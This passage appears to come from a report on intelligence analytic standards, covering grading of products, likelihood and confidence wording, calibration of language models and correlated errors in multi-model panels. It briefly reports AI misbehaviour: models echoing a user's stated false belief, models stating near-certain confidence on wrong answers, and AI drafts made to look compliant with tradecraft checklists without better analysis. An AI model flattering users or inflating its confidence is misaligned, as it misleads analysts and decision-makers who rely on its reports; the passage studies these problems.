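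Curlee argues that the ombuds is badly placed to resist pressure from the top. The ombuds reports to a deputy of the director of national intelligence, whose office may be the source of the pressure, and Curlee calls this "a complaint box held by the perpetrator". She also points out that the tradecraft rules bind analysts but not the leaders who bury or rewrite their work. In July 2026 the White House released a three-page CIA note about Chinese plans against the president that, by her account, had no date, serial number, authoring office or description of sources. Curlee is a critic of the administration, which maintains that it is restoring objectivity. But if her description of the note is accurate, leaders can release a document that looks like intelligence and meets almost none of the standards.

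Leaders can also use the standards against analysts. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel from outside the agencies, reviewed hundreds of reports and identified the 19 products that the CIA withdrew or revised in February 2026. The CIA released redacted versions of three, on women in white extremist movements, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic. In The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, a former official who read the three agreed with several others that they had no fundamental flaws in tradecraft. Senator Warner's office (2026) objected that intelligence professionals should make such judgments, not a politically appointed body. The CIA's internal review, however, had reached the same conclusion as the board. Outsiders can't settle the dispute from the announcement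 because it doesn't grade the products, but the dispute shows that experienced people can apply the same standards to the same three reports and reach opposite conclusions.

### The British standards

Britain created the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) in 2005, a year after the Butler Review examined British intelligence on Iraq's weapons. The holder and a small team belong to the Joint Intelligence Organisation in the Cabinet Office, which says they look after standards for more than 1,700 analysts across government. PHIA (2025) published the current Common Analytical Standards on March 24, 2025. They require assessments to be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely. Individual organisations can add to these standards.

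Most of this matches ICD 203, including the separation of information from assumptions, the weighing of alternatives and the duty to explain changes of view. The British rules go further on record-keeping. Analysts should keep a fully referenced version of each product for audit, with notes giving the main evidence for each judgment and any evidence against it. They should also record the techniques they used and their evaluation of competing hypotheses. An analyst who followed these rules carefully would leave much of the record that an investigator needs after an AI error. But the standards don't mention AI, so an analyst might still leave out the prompts and the model's name.

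The British standards also require judgments to be falsifiable. Each should contain a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe, so that somebody can later check whether it came true. Under this rule, an analyst would write "a missile test is likely before the end of March" rather than "tensions may rise". ICD 203 recommends clarity about likelihood and timing for the same reason, but does so under its accuracy standard. The British list has no separate standard on accuracy. It also does not describe a national grading programme like ODNI's, which makes it harder to tell from outside how closely British analysts follow it.

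### Whether analysts comply and graders agree

Mandel, Hendriks and Irwin (2022), in *Policy for promoting analytic rigor in intelligence*, surveyed 108 intelligence professionals and found strong support for every part of ICD 203, the American analytic standards, with somewhat more for its aims than for the means of achieving them. Respondents also believed that their own organisations complied well, but people are poor judges of their own organisation's compliance, especially when they are responsible for it. An outside check needs graders who can score products consistently.

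In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman identify three assumptions behind ICD 203: that people can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture the main elements of good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments. Each assumption depends on the one before it, so if two graders give the same report very different scores, those scores are poor evidence of the quality of its reasoning and even poorer evidence of its accuracy.

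IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, funded a test in Melbourne of the first assumption. Fifteen people who had or were pursuing research degrees in the humanities trained for two hours, practising on sample reports and talking through their disagreements. They then used a slightly edited version of ODNI's rating scale to score 64 reports on four invented intelligence problems. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports rather than from differences between graders or random noise.

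| Number of graders whose scores are averaged | Intraclass correlation | Usual description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | Poor |
| 2 | 0.50 | Fair |
| 3 | 0.61 | Good (barely) |
| 6 | 0.77 | Excellent |
| 15 | 0.90 | Excellent |

Averaging helps because one grader's severity and another's leniency partly cancel out. If a single grader's correlation is *r*, the average of *k* graders has a correlation of about *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* at 0.37, that gives 0.90 for fifteen graders, as the experiment found. ODNI uses two graders and a reviewer, so its correlation is probably closer to that for three people than for one, although the experiment averaged independent scores and so could not measure the effect of discussion. Professional graders might also do better than humanities graduates, but the experiment's invented problems, unlike real ones, came with all the information needed to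 solve them.

The graders' complaints are more worrying for AI analysis than their scores. Some felt the scale rewarded reports for having the right headings, regardless of the quality of the material under them. One described a report that scored very highly because it had a clear message, even though it didn't answer the question. Van Gelder had the same concern about real evaluations, where a tired or bored grader might tick a box based on superficial signs of compliance. The Defense Intelligence Agency's checklist for authors shows how this could happen. Its most important items include a clear bottom line at the top and a statement of why the subject matters. A current model can supply both for almost any conclusion.

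Like polished prose, a section headed "Alternative explanations" is now poor evidence of careful work, because a model can write one in seconds after the conclusion is fixed, with two weak alternatives and a reason to dismiss each. The CIA's planned AI "coworkers" will compare drafts against tradecraft standards, and could be useful if they catch a missing source description or an assumption stated as fact. But if they mostly help drafts look compliant, scores will rise without any improvement in the analysis, and readers will have more reason to defer to it. An agency could check whether higher scores reflect better analysis by having experts who haven't seen the scores examine the evidence behind a sample of high-scoring products.

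### Following the standards and being right

ODNI normally doesn't grade products on the eighth tradecraft standard, accuracy, because accuracy is hard to determine. A product can therefore get top marks on everything ODNI grades and still be wrong. Robert Cardillo, then a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency, reported in 2010 that the agency's products were steadily improving when measured against ICD 203. Riehle asks whether such grades mean that the products are more successful. No public study seems to have answered this by comparing grades with outcomes.

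Agencies have long tried to measure accuracy. In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its assessments of communist intentions and classed 25 as correct, 3 as incorrect and 8 as "not yet proved incorrect". The reviewers admitted that some of the wording had been vague enough to allow a wide margin of error. They also admitted that the committee had completely missed the Berlin blockade and North Korea's invasion of the South. The totals could not include these failures because the committee had made no forecast to score. In the United States, the CIA analyst Abbot Smith tried to calculate a "batting average" for national estimates and concluded that it was impossible. A good warning can look wrong afterwards if the government acts on it and prevents the attack.

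More recent attempts to measure accuracy have got further. Mandel and Barnes, in a 2014 study that Riehle summarises, had two outside experts check Canadian government analysts' forecasts about the Middle East and Africa. The error rates were low, with 5% false negatives and 7% false positives, but only 80% of the forecasts were clear enough to judge. When ODNI examined accuracy for the Office of Naval Intelligence in a 2016 report, it found that 87% of the wider intelligence community's judgments about the future were accurate, against about 56% of the naval office's. It also classed 45% of all judgments as unclear. These figures depend heavily on which questions analysts choose to answer. An office that mostly predicts no change will usually be right, but may fail to warn its government when a change is coming.

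The 2002 Iraq estimate already had some of the features that ICD 203 now requires, including stated levels of confidence and recorded dissents from the State and Energy departments, but its main conclusions were still wrong. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that better analysis would probably have reached much the same conclusion with less certainty, because Iraq's past behaviour and its obstruction of inspectors made hidden weapons a reasonable guess. On that view, following the standards would not have made the estimate right. But it would have shown readers that the evidence for the mobile laboratories came mostly from one man, and they could have given that judgment much less weight.

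## Statements of likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is the probability that a judgment is true, and confidence is how solid the evidence and reasoning behind it are. Either can be high while the other is low. Suppose customs officers have searched thousands of ships on one route and found weapons parts on 1 in every 100. An analyst asked about an ordinary ship on that route can put the chance of weapons parts at 1% with high confidence. If an informer with no track record then says that a particular ship is carrying weapons parts, the analyst might put the chance at 65% but with low confidence, because one call to the port where the ship took on its cargo could move the figure to 5% or 95%.

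Confidence can help a decision-maker choose between acting now and finding out more. Another day of enquiries would barely change a high-confidence judgment but could overturn a low-confidence one. Likelihood and confidence are still linked, because thin evidence can't justify near certainty. In a fictional example, a National Intelligence University paper that ODNI released in 2024 allows an analyst to say with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia, but calls it nonsensical to pair "almost certainly" with low confidence.

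The report on the Chinese ship needed a statement of confidence more than a statement of likelihood. A chatbot that misidentified the cargo could easily have assigned its mistaken claim a 95% probability, but an honest account of the evidence would have shown where the claim came from.

### The American scale

ICD 203 gives analysts two matching sets of words for likelihood:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
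|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive discourages mixing the two sets of terms, and a product that mixes them must explain that the paired terms mean the same thing. Neighbouring ranges share a boundary, so 80%, the certainty Rhombus Power gave for the invasion of Ukraine, could be "likely" or "very likely". The ranges also differ in width. "Unlikely" runs from 20% to 45%, so events that analysts correctly call unlikely may happen almost half the time.

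There is no such scale for confidence. ODNI lists factors that confidence may rest on, including the quantity and quality of the sources and the analyst's understanding of the topic, but does not define "high", "moderate" or "low". According to the university's paper, which covers developments up to April 2019, most agencies adopted those three levels but disagreed about the criteria. All of them looked mainly at the quality of the sources, while some also considered the number and nature of the assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. Two agencies with identical evidence could therefore report different levels, and a reader couldn't tell whether they had judged the evidence differently or only applied different criteria. "Moderate" appears to have become the default for most products.

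Senior readers also struggled when a product put likelihood and confidence in the same sentence. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, by then a deputy director of national intelligence, told analysts working on the president's daily briefing to separate the two, and the 2015 directive made this a rule. According to the paper, the confusion continued. The Defense Intelligence Agency had tried a neater solution in 1976, using percentages for the probability of a judgment and letters for confidence in the sources, but it dropped the experiment.

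The gap in the definition matters more when a model drafts the key judgments. A model that learned from past products will probably write "moderate confidence" often, because analysts did. It is also unclear what "understanding of the topic" should mean when a model wrote the judgment and a person edited it. An agency could avoid part of the problem by asking for the basis of each judgment in plain words, such as "this rests on one intercepted call that nobody has confirmed".

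### Getting a probability from a model

A product that includes a model's judgment can also include the model's estimate of the chance that the judgment is right. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) sorts the ways of obtaining this estimate into three groups: reading the model's internal probabilities, asking the model, and comparing its answers over repeated attempts.

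A model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a developer with access to these probabilities can record them. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. For multiple-choice questions, they recorded the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next piece of text and scaled them to add up to 100%. For questions without set options, they had the model write an answer. They then gave it the question and that answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability of "true".

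Internal probabilities are harder to interpret in a long report because they depend on wording as well as facts. A model might divide its probability between "ship" and "vessel", which would make each word look uncertain even though the choice doesn't matter. Commercial developers also often keep these probabilities private, as ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*.

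Asking the model for its confidence is simpler and works with any model. The user requests an answer and the chance, from 0 to 100, that it is right. But the model writes that number the same way as the rest of its text, so the number may partly reflect the wording of the request or how people usually express certainty.

Repeated sampling means asking the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its output, and counting how often each answer appears. If 14 of 20 attempts identify the cargo as steel pipe, the estimate is 70%. Somebody has to decide which differently worded answers mean the same thing, and 20 attempts take about 20 times as much computation as one. A model that makes the same mistake every time will also score 100%. Disagreement between models is another sign of uncertainty, but models that share a mistake won't disagree about it.

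None of these methods can reliably detect a lie in the source material. If smugglers forge a manifest well enough, a model may read it correctly and assign a high probability to the false cargo it lists on every attempt.

Computer scientists usually use "confidence" to mean a model's estimate of the chance that an answer is right, which in ICD 203's terms is a likelihood. An analyst who sees "confidence: 90" on a screen and writes "we have high confidence" has turned a probability into a claim about the evidence, even though the model might have produced the 90 from a single poor source.

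### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Checking this requires a record of many judgments and their outcomes.

The Brier score is a common way to grade such a record. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)² over all the judgments, where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the judgment was true and 0 if it was false. A score of 0 is perfect, and lower is better. The table below grades three imaginary models on the same ten statements about ships' cargoes, seven of them true. It also gives each model's calibration error, which is the average gap, across groups of statements with the same stated probability, between that probability and the share that proved true.

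| Model | Stated probabilities | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% for all ten | 20 points | 0.25 |
| B | 70% for all ten | 0 points | 0.21 |
| C | 90% for six, all true; 30% for four, one true | 8 points | 0.08 |

Model A loses 0.01 for each of the seven true statements and 0.81 for each of the three false ones, a total of 2.5, or 0.25 per statement. It would have got the same score by answering 50% every time. Model B is perfectly calibrated, so an agency that judged models by calibration alone could buy it, even though its figures don't help a commander decide which of the ten ships to search. Model C is slightly less well calibrated than B but far more useful, because its figures separate most of the true statements from the false ones.

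The Brier score also rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is *q* and a forecaster states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster can change only the first term, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Exaggerating certainty to impress a reader or hedging to avoid blame therefore makes the expected score worse.

### How well calibrated models are in 2026

The best models can be about as well calibrated as a careful person on some tests. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions on physical reasoning, precise arithmetic, recall of exact words from books, and facts the models could not have known. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, though one person is a weak standard for human ability. Guessing at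 random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse.

A model's average calibration error can hide much larger errors at particular confidence levels. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested logical reasoning and found average calibration errors of 12 or 13 points for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. In their worst confidence bands, however, GPT-5.2 was off by 50 points and Gemini 3.1 by 75.

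Of the available tests, searching through documents is closest to an analyst's daily work. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six leading models 41 questions about an invented archive of financial and insurance records, three times each. In one version the models had only the relevant documents, and in the other they had to find them in the full archive. With only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave every answer a confidence of 90–100%, averaging about 98%, but got 83% right. Anthropic's Fable 5 did much better in that range, where its confidence averaged about 94% and its answers were right 95% of the time, or 89% with the full archive. When its confidence was in the 80s, though, only about 65% of its answers were right.

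Sol's figures are too high, and they also have the same problem as Model B's. An agency could correct for overconfidence by printing 83% whenever Sol reports 98%, but if nearly every answer gets 98%, the reader would learn only the model's average accuracy. That average is misleading for difficult questions. With the full archive, the six models got at least 92% of answers right when a question needed two linked look-ups, but only 38% to 71% when it needed five.

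Across the six models, 72% of the wrong answers from the full archive came with a stated probability of 80% or more. Sánchez found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong because of details such as date formats, and revised scoring reduced that share to about 50%.

The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) tests whether models answer "I don't know" instead of guessing. Its AA-Omniscience test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics and penalises wrong answers, whereas many tests give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including "I don't know". Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, at maximum effort, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

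A difference that large matters when an agency chooses a model, but the rate covers only the questions a model fails. A model that knows 95% of the answers and guesses on half of the rest will be wrong on 2.5% of all questions, while one that knows 50% and guesses on a tenth of the rest will be wrong on 5%. Rates from different tests can also look inconsistent, so a reader who sees "2% hallucinations" on one page and "51%" on another needs to know what each test counted. Reported rates can also change for a single test. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it changed the hallucination rate it reported for that model on its own test from 4.2% to 2%, and Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the numbers to give its best estimate of the models' performance.

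There is less evidence about forecasts. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and then estimate its chance on each. The model was highly overconfident, although it tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it solved. The selection probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because choosing problems for their high estimates favours those on which the model overestimated its chances. The same could happen when an agency asks a model for the ten most promising leads and then asks how promising each one is.

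Tests on world events are closer to intelligence work. ForecastBench, which Karger and colleagues launched in 2024, uses questions about events that have not happened yet. Expert forecasters beat the best models of that time, but those models are now far out of date. Public forecasting questions also rarely involve someone hiding the answer. An agency could test current models on its own old questions, but a model may have learned the outcomes during training. It would be safer to record the model's probabilities on new questions and wait for the outcomes, although a new version may replace the model before enough of them are known.

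### How readers respond

Readers pay attention to expressions of doubt, but this doesn't always improve their decisions. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half the questions. For some of them, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". Others saw an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but". One group had no AI, and all participants could search the internet.

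| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges recovered most of the accuracy that people lost by using a poor AI system, while the effect of impersonal hedges was too small to be statistically significant. But participants still relied too heavily on the AI, and when it was wrong and hedged in the first person, they got only 52% of the questions right, compared with about 65% for the group without AI.

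Kim and colleagues attached the hedges at random, so they were equally likely to appear on right and wrong answers. They therefore worked like a general warning, which does more harm as the AI gets better. In the first-person group, a hedge raised participants' accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3 points when the AI was right. If those effects held at other levels of AI accuracy, first-person hedges would stop helping once the AI was right about 74% of the time. For an AI that was right 80% of the time, a first-person hedge would lower participants' accuracy by a little under 1 point and an impersonal one by about 6. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that the study's result depends heavily on the AI's 50% accuracy.

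The wording of the hedge also affected where participants thought the uncertainty came from. Those who saw first-person hedges more often blamed the AI's own limits (20.7%, against 7.4% for impersonal hedges), while those who saw impersonal hedges were more likely to think that the question was hard or the available information unreliable. Intelligence products often use impersonal phrases such as "it is unclear whether". If the uncertainty comes from the model, "the model could not determine the cargo" is probably a better warning.

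Steyvers and colleagues studied hedges that matched the model's internal probabilities. Their 301 participants read answers from older models, including GPT-3.5, and estimated the chance that each was right. With ordinary explanations, participants would rate a right answer above a wrong one about 59% or 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. The model's internal probabilities would be higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

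The researchers then varied the wording between "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure", and participants' estimates changed accordingly. To simulate a model that expresses its doubts accurately, they kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal probability. For these responses, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers were no more accurate. Most participants had no specialist knowledge, so when they doubted the model they had no better answer to give. An official might have more options, such as ordering another satellite pass or delaying a decision, and a multiple-choice experiment can't measure their effect.

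Newer studies disagree about whether showing uncertainty improves decisions. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested several kinds of decision support with 108 people planning meals for diabetes. The 18 people who saw the AI's confidence levels became significantly more accurate, and their trust in the AI didn't change significantly. But they answered each question first alone, then with the AI, and then with the confidence levels, so some of the improvement may have come from having another try.

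Villavicencio and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from showing an AI's uncertainty, and some signs of harm. They showed 192 people medical answers in one of four forms: without any uncertainty, with one score for the whole answer, with a score for each step of the reasoning, or with uncertain words highlighted in red. Accuracy was between 61.7% and 65.7% in all four groups, with no significant difference. Highlighting words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, although half of the AI's answers were wrong. Perhaps a few red words made the rest of the text look as if somebody had checked it. When each step had a score, people clicked on a source in 31.8% of cases, down from 55.7%, and searched the internet less. The researchers suggest that people used the display to judge the answer and felt less need to check elsewhere.

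The scores in that study came from an older model, GPT-4o mini, and the researchers deliberately did not select answers with good scores. This may explain why the displays did not help, since readers can't make better decisions by relying on unreliable scores. None of these experiments tested ministers or commanders, and a British study of AI-enriched intelligence is more useful for deciding what the standards should require. The experiments still give an agency a reason to test each format before using it, because a display that seems more informative may discourage checking.

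### Four ways the remedy can fail

If every sentence in a product is hedged, readers can't tell which ones to doubt. A hedge is informative only if it appears more often on false statements than on true ones. "Moderate confidence" on most products and a 98% probability on nearly every answer both fail this test. ICD 203 already requires explanations of uncertainty only for major judgments, which is a sensible start. An agency can also check past products to see whether judgments marked "very likely" proved true more often than those marked "likely". If they didn't, the model's likelihood terms aren't worth including until someone fixes them.

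A precise figure such as "83%" could make a weak judgment look like a measurement, when a model may simply have written the number. But experiments with national security professionals suggest that this danger is smaller than many analysts fear. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser found that professionals who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information than those who read verbal ones. But people who had to produce the numbers themselves became more overconfident. An agency could round a model's figure and print the model's record on similar judgments beside it, for example "about 80%; of 50 earlier judgments at this level, 33 were right". If the agency has no record for that kind of question, it should say so and leave the figure out.

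People also interpret the same word differently. In 1951 a US estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". The CIA's Sherman Kent later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. ICD 203's scale fixes the meaning for analysts, but a minister may never have seen it, so it helps to print the range beside the word. Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested this in 24 countries with the verbal scale used in United Nations climate reports, and found that readers' interpretations were closer to the official meaning when the text included the numbers. An AI model may also use "likely" as ordinary writers do, rather than as the scale defines it. Software can solve this by taking the model's numerical probability and inserting the matching term and range, which it can do more consistently than a human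 editor.

Caveats can also disappear when someone shortens a product for a senior reader. ICD 203 adds to this risk by requiring confidence levels and likelihoods to be in separate sentences, because an editor with room for only one will probably keep the likelihood. Using models to shorten products may make the problem worse. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten models and found that these were nearly five times as likely as human-written summaries to contain overly broad conclusions. Current models may do better, but agencies should test this before using them to condense assessments.

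The directive bans only combining a formal confidence level with a degree of likelihood, so an analyst can still give the reason for caution in the same sentence as the judgment: "The ship is likely (55–80%) to be carrying weapons parts, according to one informer whose reliability we do not know." An editor would then have to cut part of that sentence to remove the warning. Software could compare each summary with the full product and flag any key judgment that had lost its likelihood or its basis. Neither measure covers spoken briefings, in which the briefer chooses what to repeat.

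## Showing where AI models disagree

Asking one model the same question many times can't reveal a mistake that it makes every time. A second model might get the answer right, and a reader who saw both answers would know that something needed checking. A model panel allows this comparison, but it helps only if the models make different mistakes. Recent measurements suggest that the leading models often make the same ones.

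### How a panel works

The analyst writes a question with a definite answer, such as "Is this ship carrying parts for a weapons programme?", and sends it, with the same source documents, to several models. Each model gives an answer, its reasons and a probability without seeing the others' responses. Software or a person then groups the answers that mean the same thing. The reader sees how many models gave each answer, how far apart their probabilities are, and what each model relied on.

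Microsoft already offers a commercial version called Model Council. It sends one question to research agents built on GPT and Claude, keeps each agent's full report, and adds a "cover letter" that summarizes where the agents agree, where they diverge and what only one of them found. A busy minister would probably read only the cover letter, so a careless one could hide a disagreement that is plain in the full reports.

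Grouping the answers takes judgment. If one model answers "industrial machinery" and another answers "centrifuge components", both answers might refer to the same crates, and whoever groups them decides whether the reader sees agreement or disagreement. Fixing the list of possible answers before asking the models avoids most of this problem. Averages can also hide disagreement. Two models at 10% and 90% have the same average as two models at 50%, but only the first pair has a disagreement for the reader to investigate.

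Models also vary from one attempt to the next. If a model names weapons parts in 60% of its attempts and steel pipe in 40%, two of its attempts will differ 48% of the time. An analyst who asks two different models once each could mistake this randomness for a real difference between them, so a panel should sample each model repeatedly and show its most frequent answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses repeated attempts to measure shared mistakes. It pairs every attempt by one model with every attempt by another, which makes 25 pairs if each model tries five times. Among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, it counts how many contain the same wrong answer twice.

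Disagreement between human agencies is usually more informative than disagreement between models. The Energy Department specialists who disputed the CIA's view of Iraq's aluminium tubes had their own expertise in centrifuges, and a reader could have called them with questions. Models that receive the same documents have no informants or laboratories of their own, so when they disagree, either the documents are ambiguous or at least one model has made a mistake. Calling a split between models a "dissent" in an intelligence product would overstate its significance.

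### What agreement is worth

Suppose a ship is equally likely to be carrying weapons parts or not, and a model answers correctly 80% of the time in either case. The model is then four times as likely to answer yes if the ship is carrying parts as if it isn't, so a yes makes the odds 4 to 1 that it is. If three such models err independently and all answer yes, the odds are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%.

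Now suppose that the three models share one answer on half of all questions, and that this answer is right 80% of the time. On the other half, they answer independently. If the ship is carrying weapons parts, the chance that all three answer yes is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8³, or 0.656. If it isn't, the chance is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2³, or 0.104. Dividing the first by the second gives odds of about 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. A single model would have given 80%, so the other two add very little.

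| | One model | Three independent models | Three models that share an answer half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models agree | – | 52% of questions | 76% of questions |
| Odds that a unanimous answer is right | 4 to 1 | 64 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| All models are wrong | 20% of questions | 0.8% of questions | 10.4% of questions |
| Odds that the majority is right in a 2–1 split | – | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

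If the models in this panel had more in common, a reader would see more unanimous answers and have less reason to believe each one. A 2–1 split gives the majority answer the same odds as an answer from one model alone, because the dissenting answer cancels one of the other two.

Even odds are also too high a starting estimate for most ships. On a route where 1 ship in 100 carries weapons parts, three yes answers would raise the probability to 39% if the models were independent, but only to 6% if they shared answers half the time.

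Statisticians measure shared mistakes with a correlation, written ρ. It is 0 if two models' mistakes are independent, and 1 if the models are always wrong on the same questions. If each model is wrong on a share *p* of questions, the chance that one is wrong when the other is wrong is *p* + ρ(1 − *p*). In the example, *p* is 0.2 and ρ is 0.5, so this chance is 60%.

The effective size of a panel of *n* models is the number of independent models whose average error would have the same variance as the panel's. If each model's error has a variance of σ² and the average correlation between pairs of errors is ρ, the panel's average error has a variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*, so the effective size is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). Three models with a ρ of 0.5 have an effective size of 1.5. The effective size can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case, however many models an agency adds.

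This number is useful for comparing panels, but it does not give the odds that a unanimous answer is right. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula describes averaging, and applies directly to raw errors only if all the models' errors have equal variance. In the example, treating the panel as 1.5 independent models would give odds of 4 to the power of 1.5, or 8 to 1, but the correct odds are about 6 to 1.

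### How often models share mistakes

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) provides the best recent measurement, using models to judge which of two AI-written answers was better. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 judged 400 pairs of answers and were right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. When one of them is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with about 8% if their errors were independent. The correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.68, because models this accurate make few mistakes to compare. On 300 pairs from a second dataset, where the models' accuracy averaged only 71%, the correlation was 0.60.

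*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. Because the models' errors overlapped, the nine were equivalent to only 2.2 independent models. All nine gave the same answer for 319 pairs, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. If nine equally accurate models had made their errors independently, their unanimous answers would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the errors may be defensible readings that most of the 100 people did not share. Several of the models, such as GPT-4o, are also well behind current ones.

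In multiple-choice tests, models that get a question wrong often choose the same wrong option. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied 71 models on one public leaderboard (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025) and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random wrong choices. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because one option looked attractive. This is worrying for intelligence work because a competent deceiver tries to make the wrong answer attractive.

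Forecasts show similar overlap, but their errors are harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 past events and reported an average error correlation of 0.77. Spiro defined an error as the stated probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. On this measure, two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have identical errors even if neither had any bias. The 0.77 therefore can't go into the effective-size formula alongside the other correlations. All three models also overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is simpler and better evidence of a shared fault.

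### Why models share them

Spiro suggests three causes, without testing them: the models learn from much of the same internet text, their developers train them in similar ways to be helpful, and they have similar designs. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more wrong answers. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels, measured an average correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them.

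Buying from different companies may help less when the models are among the best available. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as three Gemini models from Google were with each other (0.40). Adjusting for question difficulty made almost no difference on the main dataset. Kim, Garg and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even after adjusting for company and architecture. Nobody has established why, but an agency that fills its panel with the best models may also be choosing the most similar ones.

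Models on an intelligence panel can also make the same error because they all read the same documents. A forged manifest can mislead every model, just as the defector Curveball misled several agencies into believing that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. If another agency had read the same reports and agreed, the conclusion would have looked stronger without any new evidence. A panel's results should therefore show how many models gave each answer and how many separate sources that answer rests on.

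One possible remedy is to give each model different documents. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which this prevented herding and led models to make more substantial revisions than when they all shared the same evidence. But no model then sees all the evidence, and a reader can't tell whether two models differ because of their evidence or their reasoning. On an important question, an agency could run the panel both ways. If the models agree when they all have every document but disagree when each has only some, one document is probably responsible for the agreement.

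The wording of a question can also bias every model in the same direction. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research by Wang and colleagues in which adding a simple opinion, such as "I believe the answer is X", led models from seven families to agree with false beliefs 63.7% of the time on average. If an analyst asks five models to "confirm that this cargo is suspicious", all five may do so because the request used the word "confirm".

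### Which models to include

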